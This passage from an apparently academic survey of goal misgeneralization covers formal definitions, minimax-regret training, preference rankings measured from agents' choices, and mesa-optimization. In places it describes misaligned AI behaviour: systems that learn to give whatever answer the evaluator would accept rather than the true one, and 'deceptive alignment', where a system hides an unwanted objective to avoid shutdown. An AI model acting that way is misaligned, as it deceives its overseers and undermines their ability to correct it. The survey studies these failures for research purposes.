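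The argument is sound, but it relies mainly on the assumption that training might return any robustly capable agent. Friedl and colleagues describe these as the agents the method may return "for all the developers know". The lemma therefore doesn't give the probability of getting the right-walker, which depends on the learning method's inductive biases. The same assumption allows training to return the ditherer, which also earns the full reward in training.

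Step 3 needs only half of the definition of ambiguity, that every policy optimal for $\tilde{U}$ is also optimal for $U$. Suppose the coin is in cell 16 during training. A walker can then reach it in five steps and do anything in the other five, so many policies are optimal for $U_{\text{coin}}$ but not for $U_{21}$. The environment is no longer ambiguous, but the right-walker still picks up the coin every time, so its training performance still gives no reason to reject it.

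### Answers that satisfy the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to systems that answer questions and are rewarded when an evaluator judges their answers correct. One utility function rewards the true answer, and another rewards whatever answer the evaluator would give. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training questions, the same policies are optimal for both functions, but the functions diverge on any later question the evaluator gets wrong. For example, an engineer might correctly label pieces of code as working or broken, and a system trained on those labels might learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

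From this, Friedl and colleagues derive their main impossibility result. If training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one, even if all the training feedback is correct. They treat predictable mistakes in the feedback as a separate case, in which every robustly capable agent is an imitator because imitating the evaluator earns the most reward. This is reward misspecification, and it does not require a shift.

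Whether the imitator in the main result has misgeneralized its goal depends on what counts as the training objective. In the theorem, the objective is agreement with the evaluator's best guess, which the imitator still maximizes on new questions. In the proof, the intended function is the truth and the evaluator's answer is the rival, so the imitator misgeneralizes. Both functions give the same scores in training, so the training run cannot determine which one is the objective. The same was true for the two teams that trained identical walkers with $R_{\text{coin}}$ and $R_{21}$.

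### Levels that separate the proxy from the goal

Definition 9 and Lemma 1 require exact optimality, which excludes some cases that matter in practice. If the coin is in cell 1 in 2% of training walks, or even one in a million, the right-walker is no longer optimal in training, so it fails the first condition of Definition 9 however badly it does at test. But training often leaves small losses uncorrected. The agents in Monster Gridworld that kept gathering useless shields had lost too little reward for training to correct them.

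*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* allows for such losses. Its setting is an environment with many *levels*, such as different mazes or different positions of the coin. The policy sees which level it is in. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$, with later rewards counting for less. The policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for that level:

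$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Given a true goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$, a level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training on such a level never penalizes perfect pursuit of the proxy. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than $C$ under the true goal. In the corridor, with the proxy "reach cell 21", the ten levels with the coin in cells 12 to 21 are non-distinguishing, and the ten with the coin in cells 1 to 10 are C-distinguishing for every $C$ below 1. Moving the coin therefore separates the two goals only if it takes the coin off the path an agent follows when pursuing the proxy. The crude program in CoinRun collected more than half the coins because they were still on its path.

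The first condition is the half of ambiguity that Lemma 1 requires. The second is weaker than substantial divergence, because only one of the policies optimal for the proxy has to be bad. If a wall cuts off cell 21, every walk is equally good for the proxy, including walks that ignore a coin in cell 1. That level is C-distinguishing, but it doesn't show substantial divergence, because going to the coin is also optimal for the proxy.

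The formalization then assumes that C-distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and that all the other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected reward over a fixed mixture of levels. It never does so perfectly, so suppose that training produces some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the paper's first theorem is that, if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training could produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$. This holds because a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in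 each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1 in 2% of training walks, the right-walker's average return is 0.98, so training with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ could produce it.

The alternative is to minimize regret against an adversary that picks the worst mixture of levels for each policy:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a probability distribution over levels. The second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment. The reason is that a policy that sees the level can be optimal in all of them, so the minimum is zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture, including the one in deployment. Against the right-walker, the adversary always puts the coin in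 cell 1, which gives a regret of 1, so no tolerance below 1 lets the right-walker through. A low average can't hide rare levels, because the adversary is free to make them common.

Conversely, a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every possible mixture of levels only if it is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum.

Maximizing worst-case reward doesn't give this protection. If a wall blocks the coin in some levels, every walker's worst-case reward is zero, so the right-walker scores as well as any other. Those levels don't affect the maximum regret, because no walker could do better in them. In a maze experiment that trained agents on worst-case reward, around 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% in the ordinary supply. The agents didn't become competent even in ordinary levels.

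The guarantee weakens when the policy can't see which level it is in. Suppose a walker can't see the coin, which is in either cell 1 or cell 21. If the walker always goes to the same end, the adversary puts the coin at the other, so the walker does best by choosing an end at random, with a regret of 1/2. If the coin is then always in cell 1 in deployment, this walker gets an average of 1/2, while one that always goes left gets 1. The theorem for this case adds the difference, here 1/2, to the permitted shortfall.

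This does not contradict Lemma 1, which applies when training covers only distributions on which the two goals agree. The regret theorem, by contrast, assumes that the adversary can train the policy in any level and that the reward there is reliable. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the adversary cannot train the policy on a level where the goals differ. The proof does not use the proxy, so the theorem rules out the ditherer as well as the right-walker. The theorem guarantees good performance generally, and so excludes goal misgeneralization along with other failures.

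### Mice in mazes

The experiments tested both approaches in three grid-worlds, each a 13-by-13 maze. In the first, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy is to reach the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing levels.

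They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and then tested the mice on distinguishing levels. The standard method, *domain randomization*, draws training levels from a fixed mixture. The regret-based methods use a second program that favours levels where the mouse's estimated regret is high. *Robust prioritized level replay* stores these levels when they come up and trains on them again, and *ACCEL* also makes altered copies of them.

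With domain randomization, the mice pursued the proxy in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels, and in the corner maze they all generalized correctly at 1%. When ACCEL had the exact regret from a program that solved each maze, it did well in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

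These results fit the theorems, but the regret-based methods fell short of the guarantee in several ways:

- The level-replay method can't train on distinguishing levels that never come up. ACCEL's altered copies didn't help in the main experiments, because the researchers didn't allow edits that would turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When they allowed such edits, ACCEL worked even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture.
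- Without a program that solves the maze, the regret has to be estimated from the best score the mouse has ever achieved in a level. In Keys and Chests, a mouse rarely gets a high score in a distinguishing level by luck, so the estimate is poor. There, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.
- Some trained mice had blind spots, positions of the cheese from which they got little reward, even though they did well with the cheese elsewhere.

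Longer training closed part of the gap between domain randomization and the regret-based methods. In the dish maze, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

The percentages also depend on how the mouse's observations are encoded. In the dish maze, the researchers encoded the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in only one, to encourage the mouse to go for the dish. When they encoded the dish in one channel, all the methods were somewhat robust, even with few distinguishing levels. The first theorem shows only that some acceptable policy pursues the proxy, and the encoding affects whether training finds that policy.

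### How low is "very suboptimal"?

All of these definitions need a line between a small loss and a serious one. Friedl and colleagues write it as "≪" and give no number. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that Langosco and colleagues likewise give no number for "low" reward. It also notes that Shah and colleagues specify no reference value, although they show a random policy's score for comparison in two of their examples.

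A random policy is a natural reference point, but it can be very easy to beat. In the corridor, the random walker averages 1/1024. A walker that tosses a coin to choose an end and then walks there averages 0.5 at test, which is 512 times the random average and half the maximum. Someone has to decide whether that counts as very suboptimal. The same question arises for the 59.13% in CoinRun, since the crude program isn't a random policy and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often a perfect coin-seeker would succeed.

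*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures the shortfall from the optimal policy and makes the threshold an explicit parameter, $C$. This is clearer than "≪", but the researchers don't fix a value for $C$ and describe their test levels only as mostly C-distinguishing "for some $C$".

### Walkers that are not quite optimal

Real agents are never exactly optimal, and any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. Each fact makes the other harder to deal with. Four walkers all go right ten times in training and differ only at test, when the coin is in cell 1. All four almost never reach the coin at test, so whether they meet Definition 9 depends only on whether they are robustly capable with respect to a rival utility function. The table shows the results for three versions of that condition.

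| Walker's behaviour at test | Any rival allowed, as printed | Rival must diverge at test | Rival must diverge, shortfall of 0.05 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right with probability 0.999 at each step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right with probability 0.5 at each step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right and left in turn | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As printed, Definition 9 requires only "some other $\tilde{U}$". A function that assigns zero to everything qualifies, so any agent that was optimal in training and does very badly at test meets the definition. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence.

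Lemma 1 uses a stronger requirement, that the rival substantially diverge from $U$. Adding it to Definition 9 at the test distribution excludes the zero function, but also the second walker, which reaches cell 21 in 99% of its walks. This walker takes each of the 1,024 possible walks with some probability, so it can be optimal only for a function that rates them all equally, including the walk to the coin. The ditherer still meets the definition, since a function that rewards exactly its moves diverges from $U_{\text{coin}}$.

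If the definition allows a small shortfall, with utilities between 0 and 1, it covers the second walker again, because that walker falls only 0.01 short of the best score on $U_{21}$. But it also covers the third walker, which drifts at random. A function that gives 1 for every walk that misses the coin diverges from $U_{\text{coin}}$, and the third walker scores 1023/1024 on it, so it counts as highly capable of avoiding the coin. Excluding goals that random behaviour achieves easily would fix this, but the ditherer would still qualify, as under Shah and colleagues' definition.

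Most people would presumably want "yes" for the first two walkers and "no" for the last two, and none of these versions gives those answers. Friedl and colleagues handle imperfect agents in an appendix, where they measure capability by a bound on regret and prove that sufficiently capable agents with enough information are honest exactly when they are truthful. But Definition 9 doesn't use this measure, and it puts no restriction on the rival. This matters little for their impossibility result, because the rival there, to answer as the evaluator would, is specific and plausible.

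Specifying the proxy goal in advance, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does, gives the desired verdicts. With "reach cell 21" as the proxy, the four walkers fall short of the best proxy score by 0, 0.01, 0.999 and 1, so a tolerance of 0.05 admits the first two and excludes the others. The drawback is that an agent with a goal nobody thought of would look merely incompetent. Someone also has to be able to define the proxy, which is easy for a corner or a dish. In Keys and Chests, the researchers found this difficult, so they reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Test levels there have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

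## Preferences measured from choices

Someone had to name the proxy before measuring how well the mice pursued the dish or the corner. An experimenter can avoid some of this guesswork by offering an agent many pairs of objects and recording which one it goes for in each pair. This suggests another definition, in which a system has a goal to the extent that its choices fit a consistent ranking. The goal has misgeneralized if anything ranks above the thing that earned reward in training.

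The main evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which ranks objects by the choices of maze-running agents. The paper uses these rankings only to measure preferences, so reading them as a definition is an inference from its method.

### From choices to scores

A consistent ranking has to be *transitive*, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Agents don't always make the same choice twice, so Brown and Young use a probabilistic version. An agent is *Boltzmann-rational* if every object $x$ has a score $V(x)$ and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

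$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(A) - V(B))}}.$$

Suppose a red cross scores 2, a red diamond 1 and a blue ring 0. The agent then takes the cross over the diamond with probability 0.73, the diamond over the ring with probability 0.73, and the cross over the ring with probability 0.88. The first two probabilities determine the third because the odds multiply (2.72 × 2.72 ≈ 7.4, or 7.4 to 1). If the agent instead took the ring over the cross 60% of the time, with the other two probabilities unchanged, no set of scores would fit its choices.

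Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every score by 10 changes them, as in the maximum entropy model. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choices reveal only the product of the size of the rewards and how reliably the agent acts on them. An agent that cares a lot about the cross but acts carelessly can therefore get the same scores as one that cares a little and acts reliably.

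If $g$ is the object that earned reward in training, the goal has misgeneralized when $V(x) > V(g)$ for some other object $x$. The decision-theoretic definitions require behaviour that is optimal for a rival utility function, whereas this one only requires the agent to prefer $x$ to $g$.

### Two objects in a maze

Brown and Young trained their agents in random mazes of 8 by 8 cells. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The goal was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, for 12 possible objects. They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which was one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

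The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. In training, these agents had seen only one object at a time, so they had never been rewarded for choosing consistently between two.

Brown and Young treated "neither" as an option with a score of zero. They split each three-way result into three two-way comparisons by dropping one outcome at a time. This is valid only if the odds between two options stay the same whether or not a third is available. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is one of the standard justifications for the Boltzmann form.

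To test consistency, they fitted scores to three quarters of an agent's object pairs and used them to predict which object it chose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers a wider set of almost 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes pairs where the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

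The result is good evidence that the choices were roughly consistent, but 89.73% isn't the share of choices that fit a ranking. An agent with no preference would show a gap of 10 points or more in about a third of its pairs by chance, so some of the wrong predictions are probably noise. But even the best-fitting scores for each agent predict how often each outcome occurs with an average error of 0.092, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Sampling noise from 100 episodes would explain only about 0.01 of that, so the agents depart from the Boltzmann model.

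One likely reason is that agents run into objects by accident. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) put an agent in a small maze with its goal and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference. Suppose an agent in such a maze always prefers A to B and B to C. It would choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The Boltzmann model then predicts that it would choose A over C 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1), but it would do so only 80% of the time. The scores therefore don't fit its choices, even though its ranking is perfectly transitive. The 89.73% test is less affected by such accidents because it predicts only the direction of each choice.

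### What training did to the rankings

To see which features drove the choices, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or a shape. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Training on a red cross or a red diamond did not determine whether the goal was the colour or the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds.

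Preferences from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited the preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

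Brown and Young built a model that predicts these rankings from the training history alone. It describes each agent by ten numbers, and an object's score depends on the numbers linked to its colour and shape. Simulated training on a goal raises the numbers linked to that goal's features until the goal's score reaches a ceiling.

A simplified version shows how this produces both effects. Suppose the ceiling is 1, everything starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and learning one feature doesn't affect the others. Each stage then splits the amount by which the goal falls short of the ceiling equally between its colour and its shape.

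| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Score of red diamond | Score of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

After the first stage, the red cross already has half its score from being red, so the second stage adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross. Diamonds keep their value because the second stage contains none, so the agent is never penalized for wanting them. The red diamond, the old goal, ends up scoring higher than the red cross, because training on a red cross makes everything red more attractive. With the ceiling that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, about 1.43, the agent would pick the red diamond over the red cross 59% of the time. This is only a sketch, since the real features differ in strength and interfere with one another,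 but it shows how retraining could produce a misgeneralized goal under the preference-based definition if the designers now want red crosses.

The full model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a predictor that gives all three outcomes equal probability. Fitting each agent separately gave an error of 0.092, the lowest that any Boltzmann-rational model could reach. The full model correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of the clear cases, and in 79.03% when the comparison ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. When fitted only to single-stage agents, it predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for chance.

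A variant that used only the last training stage did clearly worse than the full model, with an error of 0.204. A variant given both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153, so most of the full model's success comes from information about which goals an agent trained on. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so an individual ranking may partly reflect the random starting parameters.

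### Stated preferences of language models

Researchers have also looked for consistent rankings in language models, mostly by asking them for their preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. A scoring model similar to the Boltzmann one predicted the choices better as the language models got larger, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models begin the tasks they chose and also found fewer cycles in more capable models. Critics doubt that such rankings work as goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the consistent rankings, then told models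 that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges, who were also language models, preferred the writing done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, although directly urging the models to do well did improve their writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same questions inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. These studies help show whether a model has a stable ranking, but showing that a goal has misgeneralized would also require comparing the ranking with what training rewarded.

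### Degrees of preference

Scores measure how far a rival goal outranks the intended one, while the other definitions mostly give a yes or a no. An agent that chooses the rival goal 51% of the time and one that chooses it 99% of the time both have a misgeneralized goal, but the rival's score exceeds the intended goal's by 0.04 for the first agent and 4.6 for the second.

Including "neither" as an option also helps with the corridor. At test, the coin is in cell 1 and the options are the coin, cell 21 and neither. Cell 21 ranks first for the walker that always goes right and for the one that goes right with probability 0.999. For the random walker and the ditherer, the two ends tie far below "neither". The verdicts are yes, yes, no and no, as expected. No version of Definition 9 produces all four.

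This also gives a possible threshold between drifting and pursuing. Among the walkers that step right with probability $q$, cell 21 scores above "neither" once $q$ exceeds about 0.933. But the threshold depends on how long the experimenter waits. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before the episode timed out.

The verdicts in the corridor are good largely because somebody put cell 21 on the list of options and left "make exactly these moves" off it. The consistency requirement ruled nothing out there, because some set of scores fits any single set of frequencies. It matters only when the agent faces many different choices, and even then an agent can meet it without having a goal. An agent that is indifferent to everything fits a ranking perfectly, with every object tied. A definition based on preferences must therefore require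 real differences between scores as well as a good fit.

### Agents whose choices form a cycle

Requiring consistency also excludes some agents that look purposeful. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) shows that no reward function can represent cyclic preferences, and cites May's 1954 observation that preferences based on several features are often cyclic. Suppose an agent compares two objects by colour, shape and size, and chooses the one it prefers on two of the three. The numbers below give its order of preference on each feature.

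| Object | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained goal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Object B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Object C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The agent chooses the trained goal over B, B over C, and C over the trained goal. Whenever C and the trained goal are both available, it skilfully pursues C. Its designers would probably call that goal misgeneralization, but no ranking fits its choices, so under the preference-based definition it has no goal to misgeneralize. Judging the agent on that pair alone would classify its behavior as goal misgeneralization, but would give up the ranking that was supposed to make its choices evidence of a goal.

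### The verdict depends on the menu

In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It reliably went for the gem, which suggested that it had learned to seek the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents in a simpler version of the maze, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but many of the same agents chose a green line over the gem.

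Tests with only the red line would suggest that the agents wanted yellow things, while tests with only the green line would suggest that many of them wanted lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way screens encode colour. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either channel. They hypothesize that agents relying on the green channel go for the green line, and those relying on the red channel go for the gem. Such agents would have learned to follow a colour channel rather than yellow things or lines in general.

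Neither test object was the yellow line from training, so the reward function doesn't determine which choice was wrong. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that the agents misgeneralized *if* their designer wanted a line. A designer who wanted yellow things would have been satisfied with the gem.

Testing many pairs, as Brown and Young did, reduces the risk of being misled by a single pair. But their 24 objects differ only in colour and shape, and choices between objects can't reveal a preference for something else, such as a direction. If an experimenter puts a coin at one end of the corridor and a flag at the other, and swaps them at random between walks, the right-walker takes each of them half the time. It therefore shows no preference between coins and flags, although its preference for the right end over the left is as strong as possible.

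## A wrong objective represented inside the network

An engineer might discover the right-walker's preference for a direction by inspecting its network, without testing its choices. For instance, the engineer might find a program inside that ranks moves by how far right they lead. Under structural definitions, a system has a goal if something inside it represents an objective and the system uses that objective to choose what to do. The goal is wrong if the objective differs from the one used in training.

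### Networks that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops this view in detail. It calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Training algorithms are optimizers because they search through settings of a network's parameters. Sometimes the trained network also runs a search, for example by predicting where several plans would lead and picking the best. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it picks by is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective, which is used to score the network in training, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that led to good scores.

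This definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, regardless of what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

The *inner alignment problem* is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, while outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective in both familiar and new situations, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree only on past training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door, and an alternative gives 1 for reaching anything red. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, a robustly aligned agent goes to the blue doors, while a pseudo-aligned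 one skilfully goes to the red objects. The second agent is pseudo-aligned from the end of training, even if it never meets a blue door, but under the behavioural definitions it misgeneralizes its goal only when it meets one.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce such networks. In their simple model, training has $P$ bits of "optimization power", where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, and the environment has $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that can supply $x$ bits of search for itself in each situation costs $f(x)$ bits, and training spreads the rest over the $N$ situations. Training then does best with

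$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With two kinds of situation, the best network does only 1 bit of searching, which raises the total per situation from 500 bits to 500.5. With 100 kinds, training alone supplies 10 bits per situation, but using all 1000 bits to build the ability to search supplies almost 32. In this model, varied environments therefore favour mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, and they don't show that real training behaves this way.

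### What an internal objective would predict

The structural definition is attractive mainly because a network's internal objective could be used to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has observed. In the training corridor, three walkers with different programs all go from cell 11 to cell 21, where the coin is. The corridor then grows to 31 cells, the coin moves to cell 1, and each walker starts in cell 25 with ten moves.

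| What the walker's program does | Mesa-objective | Training walk | New walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right every time | None | 11 to 21 | 25 to 31, then stuck at the end |
| Searches for moves that lead nearest to cell 21 | Reach cell 21 | 11 to 21 | 25 to 21 |
| Searches for moves that lead nearest to the coin | Reach the coin | 11 to 21 | 25 to 15, still heading for the coin |

A reader can fill in the last column from the programs, but not from the training walks alone. Hubinger and colleagues care about the mesa-objective for the same reason. Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the network does. A mesa-optimizer computes its behaviour from its mesa-objective, so after a distribution shift its behaviour should follow that objective more reliably than the base objective.

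Unlike Shah and colleagues' definition, a structural definition also covers a system that has an undesired mesa-objective but behaves perfectly because people might otherwise shut it down. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

The prediction assumes that the search still works in the new situation, since a walker that plans with a faulty map may end up anywhere. It also assumes that a network that searches has a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider this reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. They also concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. This difficulty doesn't arise for the programs in the table because they are written in plain English.

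### Demski's redefinition of intent

Hubinger's 2020 scheme defined intent alignment by the behavioral objective. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski objected that this turns intent into a fact about the system's actual impact, which leaves little reason to separate the two. He proposed calling an agent intent aligned if the optimal policy for its *mesa-objective* would be good for humans. Capability robustness would give way to *inner robustness*, which means performing well on the mesa-objective even off-distribution. The implications then become

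$$\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{inner alignment} \Rightarrow \text{intent alignment},$$

$$\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{inner robustness} \Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}.$$

The new scheme omits objective robustness. Demski regretted this slightly, but thought the idea belonged more naturally in Shah's generalization-focused approach. He also hoped the new scheme would be easier to teach, because beginners expect inner and outer alignment to be a pair.

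A commenter gave a stronger reason for the change. Suppose an agent's behavior in an experiment is consistent with pursuing X, Y or Z, and the experimenter tests its capability robustness by shifting the environment and measuring how well it does at X. If it does badly, it may lack the ability, or it may never have been pursuing X. In the corridor, the training walks are consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach cell 21", so the walker that searches for cell 21 looks incompetent if the experimenter measures how well it reaches the coin. Inner robustness measures the walker against the objective it really uses, and by that measure it does perfectly. The commenter also suggested that, in principle, experiments in every possible environment could recover this objective.

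Demski acknowledged the drawback that inner robustness applies only to systems with a mesa-objective. The walker that always steps right has no mesa-objective, so the concept doesn't apply to it, even though it misses the coin in cell 1 just as the cell-21 walker does.

Another commenter agreed that intent should refer to something inside the model but didn't want to limit it to mesa-optimizers. Goals might be "messier, perhaps somewhat competing, internal representations or heuristics or proxies" that together determine behaviour. The commenter argued that if acting intentionally required a single explicit objective, humans could not act intentionally either. The commenter wanted a concept to cover the cases between a literal mesa-objective and an objective that only summarizes behaviour.

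This commenter also claimed that neither he nor Shah expected mesa-optimizers to appear in practice. Another reader was surprised by this, because an older comment by Shah, which the reader had recently read, seemed to expect them. A further reply pointed out that behavioral objectives also assume that one function can summarize a policy, and that a mesa-objective adds only the assumption that the system itself computes in terms of that function. This weakens the case for switching to behavioral objectives whenever a system's goals look messy. If a network contains several competing drives, a single objective inferred from its actions will misdescribe it too.

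### Goals without an explicit objective function

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers an intermediate concept. A policy *plans towards internally-represented goals* if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The outcomes, predictions and plans may all be implicit in a network's parameters and activations (the numbers its units compute as it processes an input). A policy may also have several goals at once, some aligned with what people want and others not.

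Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent designed to plan. One part learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another learns to predict reward. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards. If the reward-predicting part has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, those outcomes count as PlaNet's goals.

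In an agent built this way, goal failures and capability failures come from different parts. Improving the state predictions would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward predictions are systematically biased, better state predictions could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

An ordinary network has no labelled parts. Ngo and colleagues take no firm stance on how far existing networks have internally-represented goals. They argue only that such goals will become much more common as developers train systems on tasks that reward planning. Their definition excludes the walker that always steps right, because it predicts nothing. But the definition doesn't specify how to recognize an implicit prediction or how consistently a policy has to rely on it.

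### Why later definitions left the inside out

Langosco and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization as phenomena that can each occur without the other. They say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and their agents may have pursued the wrong thing without running any internal search. Conversely, a mesa-optimizer could pursue the correct objective by undesirable means. For example, a system rewarded for accurate predictions might make self-fulfilling prophecies.

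They accept in a footnote that the two ideas may become equivalent if "mesa-optimization" is defined broadly enough. Citing Shah, they prefer a term that emphasizes the connection to other off-distribution failures and doesn't depend on a notion of optimization. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally either.

This was a sensible choice for experimenters. If the definition had required a search over an explicitly represented objective, nobody could have said whether the CoinRun result was an example without first working out what the network was computing. But Langosco and colleagues still ran into the question of what was represented inside the network with their own agent.

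### Two objectives in one agent

The CoinRun agent was trained with an *actor-critic* method, which produces an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation, and training uses these estimates to judge whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by giving it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than at other stages, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the image regions that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to being at the wall, a proxy for the coin, which had always been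 next to it.

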